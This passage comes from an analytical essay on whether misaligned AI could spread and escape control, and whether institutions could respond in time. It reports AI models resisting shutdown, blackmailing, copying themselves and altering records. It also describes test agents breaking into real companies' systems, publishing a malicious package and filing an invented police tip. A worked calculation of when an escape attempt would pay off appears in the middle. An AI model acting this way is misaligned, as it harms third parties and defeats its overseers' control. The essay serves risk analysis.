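The software had no aim, yet it lost money far faster than any rogue trader because Knight had given it direct access to the market and no working limit. An AI agent with the same access would need the same simple limit, however well its developers had trained it. As with the rogue traders, though, much of the lost money went to others in the market, and the market opened as usual the next day.

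### How similar models could move together

Regulators worry that AI could make many firms act at the same time without any of them breaking a rule. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed correlated market behaviour among the main dangers of AI in finance, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains how similar models could lead firms to take the same positions and then sell together under stress.

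AI could harm financial markets most quickly by triggering a sell-off. If many funds use similar models, bad news could lead all of them to sell the same bonds at the same time. The price would fall, the models would treat the fall as more bad news, and the funds would sell again. An October 2024 International Monetary Fund report, which the Bank of England cites, found that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI.

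Withdrawals could be nearly as quick. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, many of them technology companies whose managers knew each other, withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it that morning. Those customers were people using phones, and AI agents could act faster. Suppose agents built on one model managed 30% of a bank's deposits, and the bank had enough cash to repay 20%. Because the agents share a model, a false rumour that convinced one to move its owner's money could convince them all, and the bank would run out of cash before its managers could agree on a response.

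If a dozen lenders used the same model, and it estimated the risk of default at 2% when it was really 4%, they would all charge the same borrowers too little interest. The mistake would go unnoticed for years, until the loans went bad. The Bank of England includes this kind of mispricing among its concerns, and it found that about half of the firms in a 2024 survey only partly understood the AI they used.

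In April 2025 the Bank of England thought that autonomous trading models were not yet widely used. Since then, agents have spread through finance. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reported that 52% of finance firms were using them, though that figure covers any use, including tasks such as summarising documents that can't cause a crash. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) described simulations to test whether trading agents would follow one another into a sell-off. The Bank was responding to members of parliament who had accused it of waiting to see what happened.

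*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech to central bankers, discussed what AI agents could do to markets and payments. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), Breeden feared agents would all respond to the same signal in the same way at the same time. She also doubted a person could realistically approve everything an agent does.

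Some evidence weighs against the fear that AI traders will herd. In a 2025 paper for the US Federal Reserve, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models trading decisions that people had faced in earlier laboratory experiments. The models copied other traders less than people had and relied more on their own information. This would help in a panic that spreads by imitation, but it would help less if copies of one model read the same news and independently reached the same wrong conclusion.

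### A weakness in shared cryptography

Banks, browsers and phones rely on a few cryptographic methods to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. A flaw in the mathematics of one method affects everything that uses it.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and were chosen by the US government to resist future quantum computers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) called this a strong sign that cryptography is not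 about to collapse.

The announcement is evidence of what AI systems can discover, but not of whether one would misuse a discovery. People ran the tests and reported the results, but they didn't say which methods are affected or how much computing power an attack would need, so outsiders can't tell how close the weakness is to a usable exploit. Still, somebody who kept such a finding secret might gain a way into thousands of otherwise unrelated organisations.

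Replacing the old encryption methods will take much longer than installing an ordinary security update. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable allows until 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026) reported that on 2 December the Bank told lenders to move as soon as possible. The Swiss regulator said a survey had found financial firms without concrete plans.

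Cryptocurrency is most exposed if the affected methods include the ones that protect wallets. The companies haven't said whether they do. A bank that receives a forged instruction can still call the customer or reverse the payment. On a blockchain, the signature is the only proof of ownership, so a forged one works as well as a real one. PYMNTS's *Crypto’s AI Security Threat Could Hit Prices Before It Hits Wallets* (2026) points out that investors may react before they know whether wallets are at risk. Fear of a break could cause losses even if nobody achieves one.

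### Faults, adversaries and safeguards

The main counterargument is that the financial system has survived many panics, mistakes and thefts. Share prices recovered within half an hour in the 2010 flash crash, and Knight Capital's losses didn't bring down another firm. But a safeguard that stops a fault may not stop an adversary who plans around it.

| Safeguard | Against a fault | Against an adversary | In cryptocurrency markets |
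|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halts | Strong: people get time to check | Moderate: an attacker can wait, or trade elsewhere | No halt covers every exchange |
| Cancelled trades | Strong for absurd prices | Weak if the attacker stays within normal prices | Rarely possible |
| Position limits | Strong if software enforces them | Moderate: an attacker can split trades among accounts | Some exchanges set them |
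| Settlement delays | Moderate: staff can correct errors | Strong if somebody notices in time | Minutes, or less |
| Central-bank lending | Strong for a sound bank short of cash | Weak against theft or falsified records | None |

Trading halts have the best record. A five-second halt was enough to steady the futures market in 2010, and the SEC soon introduced five-minute pauses for any large company's shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes. But halts can backfire. In January 2016 China began closing its stock markets for the rest of the day if they fell 7%, and it dropped the rule within a week because investors appeared to be rushing to sell before the market shut.

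After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 pm levels. They chose the 60% threshold after the market had closed, so an adversary could not have known beforehand that moving prices by only 50% would avoid cancellation. According to MarketWatch's summary, honest traders complained about the uncertainty, which can make firms less willing to trade in a crisis. Regulators have since made the rules clearer to both traders and potential attackers.

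Settlement delays give a victim time to stop a payment. American share trades settle one business day after the deal, so a thief who sells stolen shares has to wait for the money. In February 2016 hackers ordered transfers of $951 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York, and banks stopped or recovered all but $81 million. The hackers timed the transfers for a weekend in Bangladesh, which was followed by one in New York and then a holiday in the Philippines, where most of the missing money went. An AI system could plan around holidays just as easily, but it would still have to get past bank employees like the ones who noticed a misspelt name in one of the transfers.

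Central banks can lend to a sound bank whose customers all want their money at once, whether people or AI agents started the run. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve opened a new lending scheme within days and the government protected the bank's depositors, which helped to calm customers at other banks. But a loan can't recover stolen money or help a bank work out which of its records have been altered. Martin Moloney, a senior Financial Stability Board official quoted in The Jerusalem Post, doubts that making banks hold more capital is the right defence against cyberattacks and expects national cybersecurity centres to matter more.

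Cryptocurrency markets have very little of this protection. They never close, and no authority can pause them all. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges automatically closed more than $19 billion of bets that customers had made with borrowed money. Each forced sale pushed prices lower and triggered others. Reversing a theft requires a blockchain's users to agree to change their shared record. Ethereum's users did this in 2016, after a thief took about $50 million, but not after the far larger theft of 2025. Disagreement over the 2016 change split the currency in two.

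An AI system seeking money would do best in the market with the fewest safeguards, cryptocurrency, but damaging the wider economy from there would be harder. Cryptocurrencies lost roughly $2 trillion between November 2021 and the end of 2022, and most people who didn't own any barely noticed. Banks and investment funds have become more involved in cryptocurrency since then, so a similar fall might now spread further.

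## Whether a system would spread without being told to

The argument's fourth premise is that a misaligned system would spread without being told to. In nearly all experiments on AI worms, researchers told the agent to spread. In 2026 several agents broke into strangers' computers to finish a task, but there is no known case of an agent spreading across the internet to survive.

### Useful intermediate goals

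Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave an influential early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only aim is to win at chess. It can't win while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would help it play better, so it also has a reason to get more. Omohundro concluded that, without special precautions, the robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself.

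Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final aims would have many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their aims unchanged and gaining resources. Copying itself helps a system stay in operation, because a copy can keep running if someone stops the original.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, suppose that being off leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves nine others within reach. If an agent's ranking of the ten outcomes is random, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is one of the nine, so it will usually do best by staying on.

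The theorem is about agents that perfectly pursue randomly chosen aims. Developers don't choose aims at random, and trained models don't pursue anything perfectly. Turner himself has since warned against using the theorem as evidence about trained models.

### Whether trained models have lasting aims

A language model first learns to predict text, then to give the answers and finish the tasks that its trainers reward. This training doesn't obviously require the model to have a goal that lasts beyond the task. For example, a model summarising a report will finish within a minute, and copying itself to someone else's server wouldn't improve the summary.

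This reply is weaker when an owner gives an agent a lasting aim. An instruction to keep a shop profitable has no end date, and an agent with a memory can follow it for months. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues described a model that tried to copy itself after they told it to make money. Developers are also training models for longer tasks, in which getting resources early often helps.

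Even a system with a lasting aim might have good reason not to try to escape. In an invented example, a system has a 70% chance of achieving its aim if it behaves normally. An attempt to copy itself elsewhere would guarantee success if it worked, but 80% of failed attempts would lead its developer to shut it down for good. If the attempt has a 10% chance of working, the system's overall chance of achieving its aim is:

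0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 23%

The system would do much better to behave. It should attempt the escape only if its chance of success is above about 65%. The argument from intermediate goals therefore doesn't predict many attempts by weak systems, and their good behaviour is poor evidence about stronger ones. The argument is also hard to test, because a system that is waiting for a better chance looks the same as one with no wish to escape.

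### What the prompts asked for

The Fudan University team and a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have tested whether agents copy themselves when the task doesn't mention copying. The Shanghai team tested 21 models in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The results depend heavily on what the prompts said.

| Test | What the prompt told the agent to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
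| Pan and colleagues, main test | Replicate itself into a container | 11 of 32 models succeeded at least once |
| Pan and colleagues, upgrade | Keep the system running during an upgrade | One reported case of copying, by one model |
| Pan and colleagues, shutdown | Prevent its process from being killed | In a single run, the same model arranged for its program to restart |
| Zhang and colleagues, busy service | Bring an overloaded service back to normal | Excess copies in 0 to 10 of 10 trials, depending on the model |
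| Zhang and colleagues, shrinking service | Keep its service available as instances disappear | Excess copies in 0 to 9 of 10 trials among the main models |

In the Fudan team's best-known result, the models were directly ordered to replicate themselves, so it is not evidence that they would do so without being told. In the team's earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, neither of the two models refused the order in any of ten trials.

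The upgrade test is closer to spontaneous copying. Pan and colleagues gave an agent running Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a file announcing that a new version would permanently replace it, and the agent copied itself to another server. But the prompt had asked it to "maintain the system's persistent operation", which copying would do, and the file mentioned the risk of self-replication as the reason for the upgrade. The researchers describe a conflict between the agent's long-term goal and what people wanted, but the agent may just have misread a badly worded request.

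Zhang and colleagues ran more trials, using agents that worked on a cluster, a group of machines that can run several instances of the same service. The agents had permission to add instances. In the first test the service was overloaded and some copying was sensible, so they counted a trial as risky only if the agent made more copies than the task needed. Claude Sonnet 4 made two copies in each of its ten trials and never exceeded the requirement. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct exceeded it every time and made 66 copies in all.

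In the second test, an automatic process kept removing instances of the service that the agent was part of. Claude Sonnet 4 now made too many copies in nine of ten trials, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct never did. Chance can't plausibly explain changes that large, even with only ten trials. Zhang and colleagues attribute the results for Claude and several other models to "survival pressure".

That interpretation is doubtful. The prompt told the agent that its "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available, so even an agent with no interest in its own survival had a reason to make copies. The researchers also counted a new, separate deployment as the correct solution. If agents were copying themselves to survive, the threat should not have made Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct more restrained, especially as that model had copied itself in the Fudan upgrade test.

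For closed models such as Claude, each new copy was only a harness that still depended on the developer's servers.

A variation on the first test gives better evidence about how agents treat limits. Zhang and colleagues told four models that they were not permitted to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in two trials, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped entirely. The researchers write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials. When they added that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials. That is only one more than before, though the researchers call it a worrying sign of self-preservation.

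*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier report from the same laboratory, used a similar design and argued that the risk comes from an agent's own decision to replicate. These tests show agents choosing to copy themselves without an explicit order. They also suggest a more ordinary danger, that an owner may ask for a service that never stops and forget to say how many machines the agent may use.

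### Self-preservation and stories about AI

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave models simple tasks and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they reported that several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the work, even when explicitly told to leave it alone. In one arrangement, models sabotaged it in up to 97% of runs. The rate varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and where the instruction appeared.

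Anthropic found earlier that Claude and other companies' models would often blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace them. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now believes the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. It says newer models no longer behave this way.

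If this explanation is right, the models were playing a familiar character and may not have worked out that survival would serve their aims. A harmful act does the same harm under either explanation, but the two make different predictions. Behaviour learned from stories should appear mainly in situations that resemble the stories, and developers can train against it. Behaviour that comes from planning towards a lasting aim should become more common as models get better at planning.

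Models still sometimes act on motives of their own in simulations. Anthropic described a later set of simulated deployments in which models disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation. They altered records and hid changes to code.

The UK AI Security Institute looked for spontaneous replication, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* recorded no attempts, although models' success in its replication tests had risen steeply. This is the best evidence against the fourth premise, because a strong general tendency to replicate should have appeared somewhere as the ability grew, but it can't rule out a rare one.

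### Four intrusions during security tests

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. A fuller assessment in September added a fourth.

All of these incidents happened in exercises where Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts said that this was a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had left the test machines connected. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits.

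| Model | How its written reasoning treated the target | What it reached | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An authorised part of the test | An outside system, with administrator's rights | It had tried to abandon the exercise before breaking in |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that must be part of the exercise | Credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data | None of the runs stopped because the company was real |
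| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | 15 systems that installed its software, and a security firm's database | The software repository removed its package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the whole internet | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The early version of Opus 4.6 also read at least one person's private information, according to OffSeq, a site that summarises security news. It had tried to give up when it could not reach the intended target, but it had no way to end the exercise.

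Mythos 5 went furthest. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, and it thought that the email address required a phone number. To pay for a phone number, it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency. Those attempts failed, but it obtained an account another way. Several systems then installed the package automatically, including security companies' scanners. One scanner exposed credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database.

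This is almost exactly the reasoning Omohundro described, on a much smaller scale. Mythos 5 sought money because it would help with the next step. It didn't need a lasting aim to do this, as an exercise of about a day was enough. It didn't seek more money than the step required or try to keep itself running after the exercise.

Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. In its first report, the company also said that Claude never tried to copy itself out of the test environment. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to records and staff for a separate investigation.

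### Whether the models knew

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that this was too generous. The models had been reckless, it said, and their reasoning had been biased towards whatever conclusion let them continue.

Anthropic found the evidence for biased reasoning by rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident. Other copies of the model that saw individual results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. When the researchers added clues to the record that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

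This weakens the defence that the model made an honest mistake. A model that attacks only because it thinks nobody can be hurt should become more careful as evidence grows that real people are involved. Still, Mythos 5 had been told to break into something and falsely told that it was offline, and neither is true of most tasks.

Opus 4.7 was more sensitive to whether an attack was authorised. It identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

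The internal research model had seemed the most encouraging case in July, because it stopped on its own. But in reruns from earlier points it usually continued the attack, so the first stop may have been partly luck.

Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The incidents were rare partly because the circumstances that led to them were rare, so the low count doesn't show that models would very rarely do this. When Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

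The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the intrusions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That is reassuring about the public versions of Claude, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave such safeguards out.

### Other intrusions

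Anthropic began its review because of an incident at OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had used an unknown flaw in its test environment to get onto the internet. Over five days, the agent broke into several outside computers and used them to get into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, apparently to find the answers to its test. The agent had to break out of its test environment, whereas Claude had found an open connection.

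Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These cases make it hard to attribute the behavior to one company's training or one testing partner's mistake.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the incident at Britain's AI Security Institute was of a different kind because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Liu and Gold of CNN, the model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. It also pressured a person whose approval it needed for a task that nobody had sanctioned, an attempt to extend its reach by persuasion instead of by breaking in.

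The smaller cases that Anthropic disclosed in October may be more relevant to everyday use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own web tool. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and that one of the restrictions was a state agency's fee for its database. The form was a page for sending tips to the Philadelphia police, and Claude filled it in with invented information.

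Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could rely on new monitoring. Rijo points out that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders can't tell how common they were.

In September, Anthropic said the worst behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. The October cases don't contradict that, but some came from tests of everyday web tasks, where the same habit of going round obstacles appeared in a milder form.

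OpenAI's agents worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, while looking for information, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. The finding that Claude acted alone in Anthropic's four incidents therefore doesn't hold for the whole industry.

One earlier case is harder to explain as overeager work on a task. In *Let It Flow* (2025), researchers at Alibaba reported that an agent in training had used the company's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer, though its tasks required neither. The researchers thought the behaviour was a side effect of training the agent by trial and error.

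### Reach without a wish to spread

A system can extend its reach a long way without having spreading as a goal. Mythos 5 ran code on 15 strangers' machines because it was trying to win an exercise. It made little difference to the machines' owners that its goal was to find a hidden piece of text rather than to survive. The fourth premise is therefore easier to defend if it is limited to the claim that some systems will take access nobody gave them, because several already have.

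Critics can fairly object that this is far short of a population of escaped models. None of the reported intrusions left a working copy of a model on a captured machine, let alone one that made more copies. The 15 systems ran a program that Mythos 5 had written, while the model stayed on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could have ended the model's part in the attack at any time by stopping the run, but no one was watching it.

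The gap between the two could narrow if copying itself helped an agent do its task. An agent short of computing power has a reason to take more, and an agent that must keep a service running has a reason to put it on more machines. Agents inside AI companies might do this with the company's own hardware, and in 2026 METR assessed the risk of such unauthorised deployments.

A reckless agent would usually have no reason to maintain its copies after the task was over, so most of them would probably soon stop working. An agent with a lasting aim would have a reason to repair and hide its copies. This difference affects the number of hours in the harm calculation, because recklessness could cause severe harm for a day, but months of harm from an escaped system would probably require a more persistent agent.

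That persistence might come from selection rather than planning. Suppose one agent in a million happened to store a note to copy itself every day, and each copy inherited the note. If nobody removed any copies and hardware were free, that one agent would become about a million in 20 days, even if the other 999,999 behaved well. Lopez's chatbot personas spread in roughly this way, except that people did the copying.

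For the spread to continue, each copy has to inherit the tendency to copy itself. If an agent copies itself because of a chance misreading, its copy is no more likely to make the same mistake. But the copy would inherit a written instruction in the agent's memory or a tendency in its weights.

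## Whether institutions could respond in time

The argument's last premise is that institutions would respond too late to prevent most of the harm. Their response time has four parts:

response time = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting

Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, work out what is spreading and how, decide to accept the cost of stopping it, and then stop it. While they do this, a system that spreads at a steady rate keeps growing:

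copies at the end = copies at the start × 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose defenders take 14 days to notice a worm, two to understand it, one to decide and three to act. A worm that doubles every three days would grow about a hundredfold in those 20 days. If the defenders noticed it after two days, it would grow only sixfold. Halving the three days they take to act would help much less, since the worm would still grow about seventyfold.

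### Ten minutes in January 2003

SQL Slammer, a worm also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched about six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its growth from traffic reaching several networks, including one that nobody was using.

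In the first minute, the number of machines infected by the worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, one infected machine would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The worm actually took about ten minutes to infect more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, partly because its own traffic slowed it down. It also picked its targets at random, so more and more of its attempts went to machines it had already infected or couldn't infect.

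Many sites began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, which was fast for a Saturday. But Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine. The blocks relieved clogged networks but did not limit the spread.

Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because it used a channel that little other internet traffic needed. If it had used the same channel as web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm. An AI worm that logs in with stolen passwords and downloads a model would likewise be harder to separate from ordinary traffic.

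The Slammer worm carried no destructive code, but it led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not respond to worms that spread this fast, so defences would have to be automatic.

No AI system has spread nearly that fast. Slammer fitted into 376 bytes, and the weights of the larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests take up over 300 million times as much space. The Code Red worm is a closer comparison. It doubled about every 37 minutes, not much faster than the 58 minutes calculated earlier for an agent with Opus 4.6's laboratory success rate. It infected more than 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001. A worm can therefore be hundreds of times slower than Slammer and still spread widely before most people have reacted.

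### Fourteen days to notice

Air and colleagues point out that each of their copies took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder, a figure from a 2024 report by Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median in Mandiant's investigations rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025.

Ten days is long enough for 288 rounds of copying at 50 minutes each, and 14 days for about 400. If every copy made another in 81% of rounds, 288 rounds would produce a 75-digit number of copies, so the system would run out of machines first. With 1,000 suitable machines in reach, it would begin to run short after about ten hours. Defenders who noticed on the second day instead of the tenth would therefore be too late to limit the spread, but they could greatly limit what the copies did over the following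 days.

Early notice matters much more against a system that copies itself slowly. At a success rate of 1%, one copy would become an average of 18 after ten days, but fewer than two after two days.

Mandiant's median describes a single victim, but a worm has many, and any of them could raise the alarm. If each victim is equally likely to notice at any moment, with a median of 14 days, the first of 100 victims would notice after about five hours on average, and the first of 1,000 after half an hour. This seriously weakens the comparison with ten days. But the calculation assumes that victims notice independently, and copies of one model would probably all hide in the same way, so whatever fooled one security team might fool most of them.

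The first victim to notice would also see only one compromised server. To recognise a worm, somebody has to connect that server with others elsewhere, so victims need to tell each other what they have found. Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, those intrusions went undetected for about nine days, compared with 25 days when an outsider alerted the organisation.

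Intruders who avoid notice can stay in a network for months. The median stay was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs under false identities. Some intruders using one hidden program stayed for nearly 400 days. By then, a company that keeps its records for 90 days can no longer find out how they got in. An AI system trying to survive would be more like a spy than a ransomware gang, which has to reveal itself to get paid.

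These cases leave out victims who never noticed the intrusion, which makes the median too short, and minor infections that antivirus software removed without anyone calling Mandiant, which makes it too long.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

A harmless act can go unnoticed for a long time even when the company responsible has complete records of it. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, and Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

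The agent was not hiding, and it ran on a service that Anthropic controlled. The delay seems to have happened because nobody was looking for a stray form among a vast number of records. By contrast, people who run software repositories expect malicious packages, and the repository to which Mythos 5 had uploaded one removed it after about an hour.

A population of copies that doubles every three days could grow a millionfold in two months, but it would attract attention long before then. The Philadelphia case is better evidence about a system that stays small. A few copies that only filled in forms and rented servers could probably continue for months.

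### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Removing an intruder doesn't repair the flaw that let it in. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software flaws that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

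Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, and that share has stayed steady, so the total number of published flaws overstates the danger. But they exploit those few quickly. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7. Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI to compare software before and after an update to find out what it repaired (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers break into machines that don't yet have it.

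System owners take much longer than a week to repair flaws. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days for others. Moody's, the credit rating company, based these figures on data from February 2026, and attackers or owners may have become faster since. Even a prompt owner would often have been too late. Mandiant estimates that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before a fix was available, compared with 63 days after disclosure in 2018.

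The repair times support the survey respondents who doubted that a four-month head start would be enough for defenders. Four months is only about two weeks longer than the median repair time for flaws with no known exploitation, so a large minority of owners would still be vulnerable when the head start ended.

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software shows the same backlog before any fix exists. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, quoted in May.

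| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Not all of these reports describe real flaws, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check. A patch also doesn't protect anyone until they install it.

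VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical of the project. In it, the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger, 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, puts the number of flaws reported but not marked fixed at 4,866. Details of a flaw appear in the ledger only after a waiting period, which may explain why its count of fixes is lower than Anthropic's 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

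Both sides agree that people's time is the bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had reviewed by hand about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws it had found, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers then have to check the reports again, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor.

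### Plans and deadlines

It is hard to measure how long people take to decide, but they usually hesitate when stopping a system is expensive. A cloud company that disconnects a thousand customers on a false alarm will lose some of them. Acting before anyone understands the problem can also make it worse. Knight Capital's staff did this when they removed the working code. Planning helps with both problems because people can agree in advance who may disconnect what, and on how much evidence.

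Two 2025 studies by RAND, an American research organisation, examined such planning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* covered how governments and developers could detect an incident, warn people able to act, and contain it. It urged both groups to agree on warning signs and responsibilities before an emergency.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer considered what could be done if containment had already failed. He examined three last resorts:

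- Nuclear explosions high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics.
- A shutdown of the global internet.
- Specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers.

None of the three options for stopping an AI system that has already spread looked dependable. An electromagnetic pulse would also wreck equipment that people need to stay alive, and a nuclear-armed government might mistake the explosions used to create it for an attack. No one can switch off the whole internet, because it is made up of thousands of independent networks. Defensive programs able to spread as widely as their target might get out of control themselves. These difficulties are a strong reason to act while a system is still on a few identifiable machines.

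SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) reported that few leading AI companies had published a plan for shutting down a model that resisted human control. The finding came from Guidelight AI Standards, a group that studies AI companies' safety practices. Some companies may have private plans, and there are good reasons not to publish every detail. But a cloud provider or a government can't prepare for its part in a plan it hasn't seen.

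Several laws and codes now set deadlines for reporting incidents:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that have signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights |
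| EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity | Organisations in important sectors | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller report |

New York's RAISE Act is due to add a 72-hour deadline in January 2027.

All of these deadlines start when an organisation learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened, so they don't cover the days or months before that. California's definition also leaves a large gap, because loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury or fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A model that quietly copied itself to a hundred servers might not fit any category until it caused death or injury.

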